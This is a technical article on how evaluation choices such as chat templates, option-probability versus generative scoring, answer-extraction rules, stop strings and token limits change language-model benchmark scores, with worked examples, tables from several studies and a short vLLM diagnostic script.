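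The template used for the baseline can greatly change how much training appears to improve a base model. If training brings the 7-billion-parameter model in the table to an average of 40%, the gain is 40 points over a baseline measured with the R1 template, 13.5 with the Qwen template and 1.8 with the bare question. A researcher who tests the base model in only one format may conclude that the training taught it maths when it mostly taught it to handle that format. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports its Qwen2.5-32B baseline without a template and notes that the template significantly changes that model's results.

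### The argument over a common prompt

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used lm-eval and originally ran chat models exactly like base models. In winddude's discussion thread *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?*, the maintainers said they did this for reproducibility. After an objection that the prompts lacked the tags used in training, they accepted this as a known limitation. The leaderboard had added chat templates by September 2024.

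That led to the opposite complaint in *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, where Etherll reported that a Qwen2.5-based model scored much lower when the leaderboard re-ran it with its chat template, and asked the maintainers to undo the change. A maintainer replied that the model came with a template, so running it that way matched its intended use. At the time, the leaderboard counted only the latest run, with or without the template, but the maintainers planned to start distinguishing the two.

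The maintainer's principle is sound for a model that people will use as a chatbot. If the template lowers such a model's score, the lower score may well be more useful. But a template is weak evidence that a model is meant for chat, since some base models have one too. The leaderboard also made exceptions. In *Updated "use_chat_template" to false*, pankajmathur asked for a model to be run without its template, saying only that it should be evaluated that way, and a maintainer merged the change. In *Are instruction models evaluated with chat template?*, alexrs found that a French leaderboard's instructions left out the template option and that turning it on crashed the program.

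The main argument against templates is that they give base and tuned models different inputs, so a difference in score reflects both the training and the prompt. Mosolova and Seddah left templates out of their main results because some of their models didn't have one. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) also uses plain prompts for both kinds of model, then repeats the measurement with Qwen's template. The tuned models did better than their base versions either way, but for two of them the measured preference for the right ordering was much stronger with the template, so the plain prompts were a poor guide to the size of the difference.

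*LLM DNA* (2025) goes further and calls the template-free comparison fairer. Its task is to work out from models' responses which models are related, and leaving out the template improved accuracy by 1–3%, a small gain next to the reported standard deviations of around five points. The goal is also unusual. Chat behaviour makes a model's ancestry harder to trace because it obscures what the model shares with its base model, but someone choosing an assistant wants to see that behaviour.

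On benchmarks that predate chat models, a low score with the template may be due more to a prompt that ends in "Answer:" than to the model. Rewriting the question as a normal request would help, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

The chat template is the better default for comparing tuned models, provided that the task lets them answer in the way they were trained to. To measure what training has changed, evaluators need more than one run. They can give the base and tuned models the same plain prompt, then test the tuned model with its template and the base model with whatever format suits it. The plain runs hold the input fixed, and the others show what each model can do with a suitable prompt.

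### Keeping whichever score is higher

Some researchers try both settings and keep the better one. Westerhoff and colleagues dropped templates after they lowered scores in their test. The multilingual maths study chose its base-model template by accuracy and language consistency. A reasonable argument for this approach is that an unsuitable prompt makes a model score below its real ability, so the higher score is probably more accurate.

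Picking the better setting for each model still raises scores. In the French trivia results, it would give the 27 models an average of 55%, compared with 52% if either setting were used throughout. The 55% is a valid best-case figure, but it can't be compared with scores from a single fixed setting.

On small tests, part of the increase is luck. Suppose the template makes no difference and run scores are normally distributed around the same mean, with standard deviation σ. The higher of two independent runs will then exceed that mean by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. *A Sober Look* found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds on its maths tests, with the most variation on the smallest sets. Even at 5 points, keeping the better of two runs would add about 2.8 points on average without any real improvement.

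Testing only some models both with and without a template distorts comparisons more, because it favours the models that get two attempts. In the resume study, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest validity of any language model, at 78.1% with its template. Without the template, it scored 62.2%, slightly below Mistral-7B's 64.4%. Mistral ran only with the raw prompt, so these results don't show whether Llama is the better screener. Chen and Xiao do label each model's prompt condition, so readers can at least see the problem.

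An evaluator who wants to use each model's better setting can choose it on a separate set of practice questions, giving every model the same options, and then run the real test. Publishing the scores for both settings takes one extra run per model and lets readers check whether the ranking depends on the setting.

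## How the answer is read: option probabilities, generated text and extraction rules

Probability scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Generative scoring has the model write a response, then uses a fixed rule or another model to extract the answer. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, one model scored 41 points higher with probability scoring than with generative scoring on the same questions. Changing the extraction rule moved another model's score by nearly 80 points.

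### From token probabilities to a choice

Probability scoring uses the sum of token log-probabilities given earlier, log P(a | x), where x is the prompt and a is one of the options. Each token's log-probability is zero or less, so an extra token can never raise the sum, and long options tend to lose to short ones. Biderman and colleagues describe three corrections:

- per token: log P(a | x) divided by the number of tokens in a
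- per byte: log P(a | x) divided by the number of bytes in a
- mutual information: log P(a | x) − log P(a | x₀), where x₀ is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" with no question

The per-token version depends on the tokenizer, since two models may split the same answer into different numbers of tokens. The per-byte version avoids that problem (in plain English text, one byte is one character). The mutual-information version measures how much the question raises an option's probability, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common regardless of the question. lm-eval reports accuracy from the plain sum as `acc` and from the per-byte version as `acc_norm`, so "accuracy" in a paper could mean either.

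Suppose the prompt is "Question: What is the main cause of ocean tides? Answer:", and the harness scores the full text of each option. The six tokens of the correct option might have log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.4, −0.7, −0.1, −0.2 and −1.2, which add up to −4.8.

| Option | Tokens | Sum | Per token | Per byte | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 1 | **−3.0** | −3.0 | −0.75 | 3.0 |
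| The gravitational pull of the Moon | 6 | −4.8 | **−0.8** | **−0.14** | **10.2** |
| Earthquakes | 2 | −6.2 | −3.1 | −0.56 | 2.8 |
| The heat of the Sun | 5 | −8.0 | −1.6 | −0.42 | 6.5 |

In each column, the harness picks the option with the highest number, shown in bold. With the plain sum, it picks "Wind" and marks the model wrong, but it marks the model right with any of the corrections.

The harness can also list the four options in the prompt, label them A to D, and compare the probabilities of the letters. Each letter is normally a single token, so length no longer matters, and one pass through the model gives all four probabilities. If they are 0.10 for A, 0.62 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.08 for D, the harness picks B, the correct answer. It ignores the remaining 0.15, which belongs to all the other tokens the model might have written next. It would still pick the most probable letter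 if the four probabilities added up to only 0.001, but that choice might mean very little.

With generative scoring, the model might respond to the lettered question: "A common guess is wind, but the Moon's gravity causes the tides. The answer is B." A rule that accepts only a bare letter finds no answer. A rule that takes the first standalone capital from A to D matches the opening word and returns A. A rule that takes the last such letter returns B, the correct answer.

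### Letters or full answers

Biderman and colleagues tested how much the choice of scored text matters, using five base models and no solved examples. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they compared two setups. In one, the prompt showed only the question, and the continuations were the full answers. In the other, the prompt also listed the options, and the continuations were their letters. On MMLU, both prompts listed the options and only the continuations differed.

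| Model | ARC, full answers | ARC, letters | MMLU, full answers | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

Guessing would give about 25%. GPT-NeoX and Falcon do little better than that with letters, although their ARC scores with full answers show that they can distinguish some right answers from wrong ones. They probably can't connect an answer to its label. Mistral and Mixtral do much better with letters, perhaps partly because they can compare the options before choosing. Mistral leads Falcon on ARC by 10 points with full answers and 46 with letters, so the measured gap between the two models depends heavily on the answer format.

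Readers often can't tell from a published score which prompt version the developers used. Biderman and colleagues found that their lettered prompt gave ARC results consistent with the published ones for Mixtral and the largest Llama 2 model, while the other prompts they tried did not. They concluded that the developers had probably used letters for ARC without documenting it.

### The MMLU dispute of 2023

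The same issue caused a public argument in 2023, when Meta's LLaMA models got surprisingly low MMLU scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users in a Hugging Face discussion pointed to a tokenization problem in the leaderboard's version of lm-eval that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. A separate script gave the largest LLaMA model about 63% and Falcon-40B only 49%, far below Falcon's leaderboard score. One user objected that this script, unlike the original MMLU code, had the models generate their answers.

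Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three implementations of MMLU on the same set of models. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. lm-eval listed the same lettered options but scored the full text of each answer. HELM, Stanford University's evaluation harness, had the model write a letter. As mentioned earlier, even the ranking of the models changed between implementations.

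All three are reasonable ways to run a multiple-choice test, but they give the model different tasks. In the original code, the correct letter only has to be more probable than the other three. When the model writes its answer with greedy decoding, that letter has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. If the correct letter, B, has a probability of 0.2, the other letters each have less than that, and "The" has 0.7, the model is marked correct under the first method but may be marked wrong under the second.

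lm-eval scored full answers until version 0.4.0, and its standard MMLU task now uses letters. Stanford kept generation. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports a complete run in which the models wrote a letter after the same five examples per subject, with the same prompts for every model except Claude, and with all prompts and predictions public. Generation also has the advantage of working through chat-only interfaces.

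### When probabilities and generated text disagree

*Inference for Reasoning Models* tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four configurations. When the model generated its answers after the chat template, it scored 77.2% with no solved examples and 75.2% with five. Probability scoring on a plain prompt with five examples gave 75.8%. The fourth configuration compared the answer letters' probabilities at the first position after the chat template and gave the 21.1% mentioned earlier.

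The first three results show that the two methods can agree closely. The fourth went wrong because the harness compared the letters' probabilities at the start of the response, where the model, if allowed to write freely, would often put something other than a letter. The letters' relative probabilities at that point are a poor guide to which option it would eventually choose.

The size of this error depends on the model. The gap between scores from generated text and scores from letter probabilities under a chat template was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The study didn't establish why the gap varied. An evaluator who had tested the set-up only on Mistral-7B could easily have missed the error.

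Berriche and colleagues found differences in both directions on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. The table gives averages over the benchmark's five tasks. The last column comes from their own harness, where the models had room to write a full response.

| Model | Generated text, pattern rule | Option probabilities | Generated text, common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
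| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5% | 26.7% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Primus-Merged | 79.0% | 73.8% | 75.1% |

Gemma-4 scores much lower than Qwen3.6 in the first column and much higher in the second, but the two are almost level in the common harness. This suggests that the first method failed for Gemma and the second for Qwen, though the common harness also changed other settings. GPT-OSS's scores from the two methods are within about a point of each other, yet both are close to chance and almost 60 points below its score in the common harness, so agreement between the methods is weak evidence that a score is right.

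A fixed correction for each model would not work either. On the audit's 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, Qwen3.6 scored 57% with generated text and 80% with probabilities, whereas on RedSage-Bench it scored higher with generated text. Large gaps are unusual, though, and the median difference among the affected models was 2.8 points.

Probability scoring is still useful during training, when developers want to test many versions of a model with little compute. It needs at most one pass through the model per option, while generation needs one for each token. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) turned four generative benchmarks into multiple-choice tests by adding wrong answers, including plausible ones and ones borrowed from other questions. Across training checkpoints of eight base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, scores on the two versions had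 an average correlation of 0.71 to 0.87, depending on the benchmark. The multiple-choice versions ran about 35 times faster.

Scoring only the correct answer's probability, with no wrong options for comparison, takes even less compute but was much less reliable. When Hangya and colleagues tested this shortcut, the average correlation was 0.81 on GSM8K but −0.58 on the trivia benchmark, where the models tended to give the reference answers less probability as their written answers improved.

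A correlation during training doesn't make the two scores interchangeable, and Hangya and colleagues present their method only as a way to monitor progress. Biderman and colleagues make a similar distinction. Option probabilities can reveal some ability in a small or base model that can't yet write a usable answer, while generation is closer to how people use a chatbot. Generation is therefore the better default for a finished assistant, if the harness can extract the answer from the model's text.

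### Finding the answer in the text

*Inference for Reasoning Models* isolates the effect of the extraction rule by scoring one saved set of Qwen3-8B responses to all 1,319 GSM8K questions with three different rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Taking the number after four hash marks gave 87.87%, or 33 fewer correct answers. The third rule searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, and used the last number only if it found neither. It often picked up a number from the middle of the working, and the score fell to 54.59%.

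The strict hash-mark rule lowered the score much more in a test by Singh. Qwen2.5-1.5B often wrote a dollar sign after the hash marks, which lm-eval's strict filter rejects. The filter found no answer in 617 of 1,000 responses, including 336 that another extractor marked correct. Changing the extractor raised the score from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same responses.

In the follow-up test on 200 GSM8K questions, Singh compared lm-eval's two built-in filters on the same responses. The model scored 57.5% with the flexible filter and 12.0% with the strict one. Switching to the strict filter changed 45.5% of the marks, all from right to wrong. Replacing the model with a compressed version changed 28.7% of the marks on average, counting changes in either direction.

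The strict rule lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 2.5 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by more than 30. Using the same extractor for every model can therefore still distort a comparison, because some models happen to write in the format it accepts.

RedSage-Bench has three extraction rules, none of them designated as official. Exact match requires the response to be only the correct letter, prefix match requires it to begin with that letter, and the third rule searches the text for a letter. GPT-5.4 scores 90.7% under both exact match and prefix match. Primus-Merged, which tends to give the letter and then continue in prose, scores 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. Even RedSage-Qwen3, a model from the benchmark's developers, scores 10.8% and 86.0%, respectively.

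Making a rule more tolerant can introduce new errors. On one task in SECURE, another of the audited benchmarks, Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the list of options in 950 of 1,072 responses. The extractor took the first option letter it found, which in a repeated list is always A. For comparisons, Berriche and colleagues used a more careful rule that looks for an explicit "Answer:" line, then a line with a single letter, then weaker clues. One of the fallbacks accepts any line whose first character is a letter from A to D, unless a closing bracket follows. As printed, this would read a line beginning with "Because" as option B.

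A score can also depend on where the extractor looks for the answer. In CTI-Bench, which tests knowledge of cyber threats, one prompt requires a coded severity rating on the last line, but the released extractor takes the last rating anywhere in the response. Berriche and colleagues compared this with a rule that read only the last line, and the two disagreed in 30.4% of the cases where at least one found a rating. In one response, Primus-Merged gave the right rating and then continued with unrelated text, so the released extractor marked it correct while the last-line rule found no rating.

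### Deciding whether two answers match

After extracting an answer, the harness compares it with the reference. A string comparison treats 18, $18 and 18.0 as different answers, while an equivalence checker reads each as a mathematical expression and tests whether the values are equal. Hugging Face developed an open tool for this, Math-Verify, and used it in 2025 to re-score the maths portion of its Open LLM Leaderboard. *Inference for Reasoning Models* favours this approach in principle but didn't test it. It recommends checking any such tool against hand-marked responses, including ones with units, several boxed answers or numbers left over from the working.

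Equivalence is harder to define outside maths. In one CTI-Bench task, the model must name the group behind a cyberattack. APT28 and Fancy Bear are two names for the same group, so a fair scorer should accept either. But the benchmark's code can also give credit for a different group that is related to the right one. Giving this credit raised Llama-3.3's score from 44% to 70% across 50 questions. Extraction software cannot determine whether a related group deserves credit, because that depends on the purpose of the test.

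### Models as extractors

A language model can handle varied wording that defeats a fixed rule. Berriche and colleagues' harness uses a single call to GPT-5.4 to extract and mark each answer. The harness deletes any separate reasoning block, then sends GPT-5.4 the question, the correct answer and the response, with instructions to copy out the final answer without correcting it and decide whether it matches the correct one. If the response mentions several possibilities without settling on one, GPT-5.4 should report that there is no answer. Llama-3.3, for example, got no mark for a response in which it named the right category of software weakness early on, then contradicted itself repeatedly and never reached a conclusion.

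People checked a random sample of 80 of these decisions and agreed with every one, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 4%. The 120 harder cases mentioned earlier came from responses where GPT-5.4 had found no answer or had disagreed with a fixed rule. In its seven errors on those cases, it sometimes credited an answer the tested model hadn't committed to and sometimes missed an answer in messy output. Two of the errors came from a mismatch on true-or-false questions, which the researchers corrected before calculating the scores.

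GPT-5.4 receives the correct answer before it extracts the model's answer, which might make it more likely to find the correct answer in an ambiguous response. A safer design would extract the model's answer without providing the correct one, then compare the two in a separate step.

A model that marks responses may score its own too highly. GPT-5.4 gave itself a score 0.22 points higher than the one Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it, but this difference is tiny, and GPT-5.4 scored Llama-3.3 lower than Sonnet did by almost the same amount. Reproducing the scores later may be a bigger problem, because a company can change or withdraw the model that did the marking. Evaluators who use a model to mark responses should publish its exact version, prompt and settings along with the responses.

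### Responses with no readable answer

The extractor cannot read an answer from some responses, perhaps because the model did not follow the requested format or a stop string ended the response too soon. Suppose there are n questions, v readable answers and c correct ones. The evaluator can report c/n, which counts unreadable responses as wrong, or c/v, which leaves them out.

The most extreme case in the audit comes from a CTI-Bench task that asks the model to assign each of 1,000 descriptions of software flaws to a standard category. Gemma-4 gave 53 empty responses and another 945 that contained no category, some of which only repeated a number. The other two were correct. The benchmark's released scoring method divides correct answers by readable answers, so it reported 100%, while dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%.

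Neither figure is a good estimate of what Gemma-4 can do. The table compares both calculations with the score from Berriche and colleagues' common harness for this case and three others.

| Model and task | Correct ÷ readable | Correct ÷ all | Common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench flaw categories | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron, SECURE weaknesses | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
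| Llama-3.3, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Primus-Merged, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

Dividing by the number of readable answers happens to give a good estimate for Llama-3.3, but the estimate is 29 points too high for Gemma-4 and 27 too low for Primus-Merged. This method works only if the readable responses are typical of the rest. They may well not be, since a model could produce more unreadable text on harder questions. A model could also raise its score by answering only when it was likely to be right.

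If a benchmark reports the number of unreadable responses, readers can calculate that the share of responses containing a correct answer must lie between c/n and (c + n − v)/n. In the table, this range is 25% to 87% for Llama-3.3 and 0.2% to 100% for Gemma-4, so the Gemma-4 run provides almost no information about the model's knowledge.

Counting unreadable responses as wrong is the better default, because a model can't gain from them and a strangely low score will probably lead someone to check the output. Failures on the evaluator's side aren't the tested model's fault, so Berriche and colleagues' harness drops a question if the call to GPT-5.4 fails.

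On tasks with graded marks, evaluators have to decide how large an error to assign to an unreadable response. AthenaBench, another of the audited benchmarks, converts the average error in a model's severity ratings into a score: 100 × max(0, 1 − average error/7.7). Its released code leaves out unreadable ratings. Berriche and colleagues instead gave each of these an error of 10, the largest possible, and Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4 to 0. This penalty is so harsh that a model with perfect ratings on 23% of the questions and unreadable ones on the rest would also score 0, because its average error would be 7.7.

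### Is following the format part of the test?

One could object that lenient extraction rules hide a real weakness, and that a model that can't follow a simple format should get a low score. Someone who asks for a bare letter and gets a paragraph has reason to complain, and a program that expects a number may crash when it receives a dollar sign.

Counting an unreadable response as wrong is right when the format is part of the task. If a model has to produce JSON or a tool call for another program, a response that the program can't read is a failure, however sensible it looks to a person. IFEval marks models strictly because it measures how well they follow instructions. The prompt has to state the requirement clearly, and the rule has to check only that requirement.

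Most knowledge and reasoning tests don't meet these conditions. Berriche and colleagues reviewed their eight benchmarks and found that none was designed to measure format compliance. GSM8K, for example, is meant to test arithmetic reasoning, and a dollar sign in front of a correct price is irrelevant to that.

Strict extraction rules can even lower a model's score for following the prompt literally. CyberMetric, another cybersecurity test, ends its prompt with "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X stands for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the X itself in 404 of 500 responses. The extractor accepts only A to D, and Gemma-4 scored 4.0%. With clearer instructions in the common harness, it scored 95.2%.

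Evaluators who care about both correct answers and correct format can score the answers with a tolerant extractor they have checked by hand, and separately count how often the model followed the format. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in Singh's 200-question test, they would report that 57.5% of its answers were right and that 12.0% were both right and in the exact form the strict filter matches.

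## Stop strings and end tokens

An extraction rule can only find an answer that the model wrote before generation stopped. Generation stops when the model produces an end token, when the software finds a stop string, such as a newline or "Question:", or when the response reaches the token limit. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues found that one model scored 0.0% on a benchmark with a newline as the stop string, and 85.9% after they removed the newline and raised the token limit.

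### How the software detects an ending

After every new token, the inference engine, the program that runs the model, checks whether the response should end. According to the documentation for Forgather, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, Hugging Face's Transformers library has one check for end tokens and another for stop strings, as well as limits on length and time. The response ends as soon as any of these conditions is met.

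To detect an end token, the engine compares the newest token's number with a list from the model's configuration. Stop strings are harder to detect because the same text can come out as different tokens. "Question:" might be two tokens, "Question" and a colon. A blank line might be two newline tokens, a single double-newline token, or part of a token that also contains the full stop before it. Engines therefore turn the tokens back into text and search that. vLLM uses the number of characters the newest token added to search only the end of the text. Modular's MAX engine also offers a check for an exact sequence of tokens, but this would miss the same text split into different tokens.

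Stop strings are matched without regard to word boundaries, so "stop" would end a response in the middle of "unstoppable", and "." would end one in the middle of 12.25.

By default, vLLM removes the stop string from the text it returns. Transformers leaves it in, so lm-eval cuts the text at the stop string afterwards. In both cases, the saved response doesn't show which string ended generation.

An lm-eval task file lists its stop strings under `until`. If the file has no generation settings, the harness uses the separator between few-shot examples, normally a blank line, as the stop string. It also adds the model's end token to the list. EleutherAI's *Releases* dates this rule to the release after version 0.4.1. EleutherAI says command-line generation settings override the task's own, so a user who supplies a new `until` list should include any of the task's strings that are still needed.

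Software bugs and mistakes in task files can also change where a response stops. In lm-eval 0.4.0, a bug sometimes cut off responses from Hugging Face models too early. EleutherAI also warns about quotation marks in YAML task files, where `"\n"` is a newline but `'\n'` is a backslash followed by the letter n. A model will almost never write those two characters, so a task file with the wrong quotes effectively has no stop string.

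### Why base models need stop strings

After a few solved problems, a base model is likely to continue with another one. Suppose two solved examples come before this question: "Ana has 5 apples and buys 4 more. How many does she have?" Without a stop string, a base model might write:

```
5 + 4 = 9. The answer is 9.

Question: Ben has 12 pens and loses 5. How many are left?
Answer: 12 - 5 = 7. The answer is 7.

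Question: A bus has
```

It could carry on like this up to the token limit. A filter that takes the last number would return 7 here, so the harness would mark a correct answer wrong. With "Question:" as the stop string, the harness keeps only the first line:

```
5 + 4 = 9. The answer is 9.
```

The filter now returns 9, and the evaluator saves the cost of generating the extra problems.

An ideal stop string is one the model always writes after an answer and never within one. "Question:" comes close for a base model that copies the layout of the examples. Chat models normally end their own turns, and their answers often contain blank lines, colons and lists. The blank line used as a stop string in the tutorial's GSM8K file would cut off a chat model that wrote "Let's work through this step by step" and then started a new paragraph. The bare colon that cut off the working in the typing-speed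 question was one of the Open LLM Leaderboard's stop strings for GSM8K. Hugging Face acknowledged in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that the colon "unfairly pushed down the performance of many verbose models".

### A full stop in DROP

In November 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to the Open LLM Leaderboard. DROP gives the model a paragraph and asks a question about it that requires some reasoning, such as counting or sorting items. Within three weeks, it was clear that most models were scoring below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about the investigation that followed, traces the low scores to the stop string and a fault in the scoring code.

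The stop string was a full stop, so if the answer was 12.25, the response ended at the decimal point and the model's answer was recorded as 12. The team behind Zeno, a tool for exploring evaluation results, examined the responses of five models and found that none got any decimal answers right.

Whole-number answers had the opposite problem, because a bare number has no full stop after it. In the discussion *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), the user binhtang posted an example in which Mistral-7B correctly answered 10, left a blank line, then wrote the first sentence of a new passage about the New Orleans Hornets basketball team.

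DROP's main score, F1, penalises extra words. It combines precision, the share of the response's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one of Hugging Face's examples, the correct answer is 10, and the model responds with 10 followed by a sentence about a census. The scoring code reduces the response to seven distinct words, so precision should be 1/7 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.25. The response actually scored 0. The code converts numbers to a standard form, which turned the correct answer into 10.0. But it didn't treat a line break as a gap between words, so it read the response's 10 and the word "Passage" on the next line as one item. It didn't recognise that item as a number and convert it, so the 10 didn't match 10.0.

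Better models were more likely to copy the layout of the solved examples and start a new passage, so they could score lower than weaker ones.

Hugging Face tried cutting the saved responses at the first newline and scoring them again. The new scores correlated well with the leaderboard's other results, but re-scoring couldn't restore digits the models never wrote. In 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the response had the right digits before the point. Many other responses ended in a number that the full stop might have cut short. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to re-run more than half of the examples, and the whole leaderboard update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP. Since lm-eval's version closely followed the official DROP code, fixing the problem properly would also have required a new version of the evaluation. Hugging Face withdrew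 the task until a new version was available.

### A newline in RedSage-Bench

Hugging Face proposed replacing the full stop with a newline, which suits a model that writes a short answer on one line. RedSage-Bench also stops at a newline, apparently because the expected response is a single letter. Berriche and colleagues found that this setting caused one of their ten models, Qwen3.6, to fail. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and the newline ended its responses early in the reasoning, so the extractor received empty text.

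Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five of the benchmark's tasks. In the corrected run, it scored between 81.4% and 90.1%, averaging 85.9%.

The stop string may not account for all of that gain. Berriche and colleagues describe it in one place as the only difference between the two runs, but their list of settings shows that they also raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048. They measured the two changes together. The newline is enough to explain the 0.0%, because an empty response can't be right. Removing it alone might not have raised the score to 85.9%, since 100 tokens leave little room for both reasoning and an answer.

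The documentation for all eight audited benchmarks omits the stop strings. An evaluator who rebuilt RedSage-Bench from its description might therefore use no newline stop, and could get a very different score for Qwen3.6 than the released code gives.

### Removing the reasoning first

With a reasoning model, it is safest to let the model finish, delete the reasoning, and only then cut the answer at a newline if the task requires it. Berriche and colleagues did this in their corrected pipeline.

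lm-eval has had an option for deleting the reasoning, `think_end_token`, since July 2025. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) lists it for the Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang backends. The user supplies the marker that closes the reasoning block, and the harness strips the reasoning from the response. This only helps if the model gets as far as an answer. If the engine has already stopped at a newline in the reasoning, there is no answer to keep. Anyone who uses the option should also go through the task's `until` list and remove strings that could easily appear in the reasoning. Even "Question:" is risky, because a model may begin by restating the problem.

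NVIDIA's evaluation software has a similar feature that lets the user set both the opening and closing markers. It also saves statistics on the length of the reasoning and the remaining text. If a model that normally reasons at length averages only a few words, something is probably ending its responses early.

### When a chat model runs past its answer

Chat models learn to end each reply with an end-of-turn token, which may differ from the end-of-text token that ends a document. Llama 3 has both. If the engine stops only at the end-of-text token, generation continues even after the model has ended its reply correctly. The model may then write the user's next message and answer that too. This affects the score in much the same way as when a base model invents new questions.

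When a model keeps generating past the end of its turn, the cause is often a configuration file. A tokenizer's configuration usually names one end token, while a separate generation configuration can list several. Transformers uses the generation configuration, according to Forgather, but a program that reads only the tokenizer's file can miss the end-of-turn token. A program may also replace the model's usual end tokens with the user's stop list instead of adding the list to them.

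An evaluator can add the text of the end-of-turn marker to the task's `until` list. This works only if the engine keeps special tokens when it converts the response to text, since otherwise the text won't contain the marker.

Setting the correct end token doesn't stop generation if the model never produces that token. A base model run with a chat template may not have learned to write the end-of-turn token. Tuned models can also fail to stop, as Gemma-4 did when it copied CyberMetric's placeholder, "ANSWER: X", and repeated it until it reached the token limit.

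### Finding out why each response ended

The text of a response is often not enough to diagnose these problems. EleutherAI defines the output of lm-eval's `generate_until` as one string per request, with no field for the reason generation stopped. The engine may have that information. vLLM's `finish_reason` shows whether a response reached the token limit or stopped for another reason. Its `stop_reason` gives the stop string or token that matched, as an answer on the vLLM forum explains in *How can I determine which specific stop token triggered the termination?*. It is empty if the model produced its ordinary end token.

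An evaluator can send a sample of the saved prompts straight to vLLM with the benchmark's own settings and count the endings. This example uses RedSage-Bench's newline and its limit of 100 tokens:

```python
from collections import Counter
from vllm import LLM, SamplingParams

llm = LLM(model="MODEL_NAME")
params = SamplingParams(temperature=0, max_tokens=100, stop=["\n"])
prompts = [...]  # saved prompts, chat template included

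endings, empty = Counter(), 0
for result in llm.generate(prompts, params):
    r = result.outputs[0]
    endings[(r.finish_reason, r.stop_reason)] += 1
    empty += not r.text.strip()

print(endings)
print(empty, "empty out of", len(prompts))
```

Nearly every Qwen3.6 response would likely end at the newline and be empty. A working chat model should end most responses with its own end token.

The two counts are more useful together, because empty responses can have other causes. On CyberMetric, Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions and Primus-Nemotron for 401. Berriche and colleagues traced the empty responses to the placeholder in the prompt, and both models gave valid responses once it was removed. Changing the stop strings would probably have made no difference.

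Counting empty responses would not have caught DROP's shortened decimals, because a decimal cut to 12 still looks like a complete answer. The clue was that every model Zeno examined had failed on every decimal. An evaluator can check for this kind of fault before running any model by searching the benchmark's correct answers for each stop string. In DROP, a search for the full stop would have found every decimal answer.

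## Token limits and reasoning models

The token limit is the maximum number of new tokens the harness allows per response, and the truncation rate is the share of responses that this limit cuts off. When the truncation rate is high, the score may depend more on the limit than on the model. In one test from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

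### The limit and the context window

The setting has a different name in each program: `max_gen_toks` in lm-eval, `max_new_tokens` in Transformers and `max_tokens` in vLLM. It covers only the response. A model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, which the prompt and the response share:

prompt tokens + response tokens ≤ context window

The longest possible response is the token limit or the space the prompt leaves in the context window, whichever is smaller. With a window of 32,768 tokens and a prompt of 4,000, a limit of 32,768 allows only 28,768. Adding few-shot examples reduces this further, even though the limit in the settings stays the same. If a request doesn't fit, the software has to reject it, shorten the response or cut the prompt, and cutting the start of the prompt could remove the instructions.

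Models can lose accuracy when the token limit is too low, even if they have a large context window. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* tested maths models with context windows of 131,072 and 32,768 tokens and found this drop in both groups.

### From 8 tokens to 4,096

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports two sweeps of the token limit with Qwen3-8B. Each sweep used greedy decoding on all 1,319 GSM8K questions and changed only the limit.

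| Token limit | Truncation rate, first sweep | Accuracy, first sweep | Accuracy, second sweep | Mean tokens used, second sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% | – | – |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% | – | – |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% | – | – |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% | – | – |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% | 51.55% | 235.0 |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% | 91.96% | 286.3 |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% | 93.25% | 290.4 |
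| 2,048 | – | – | 93.25% | 290.7 |
| 4,096 | – | – | 93.18% | 293.3 |

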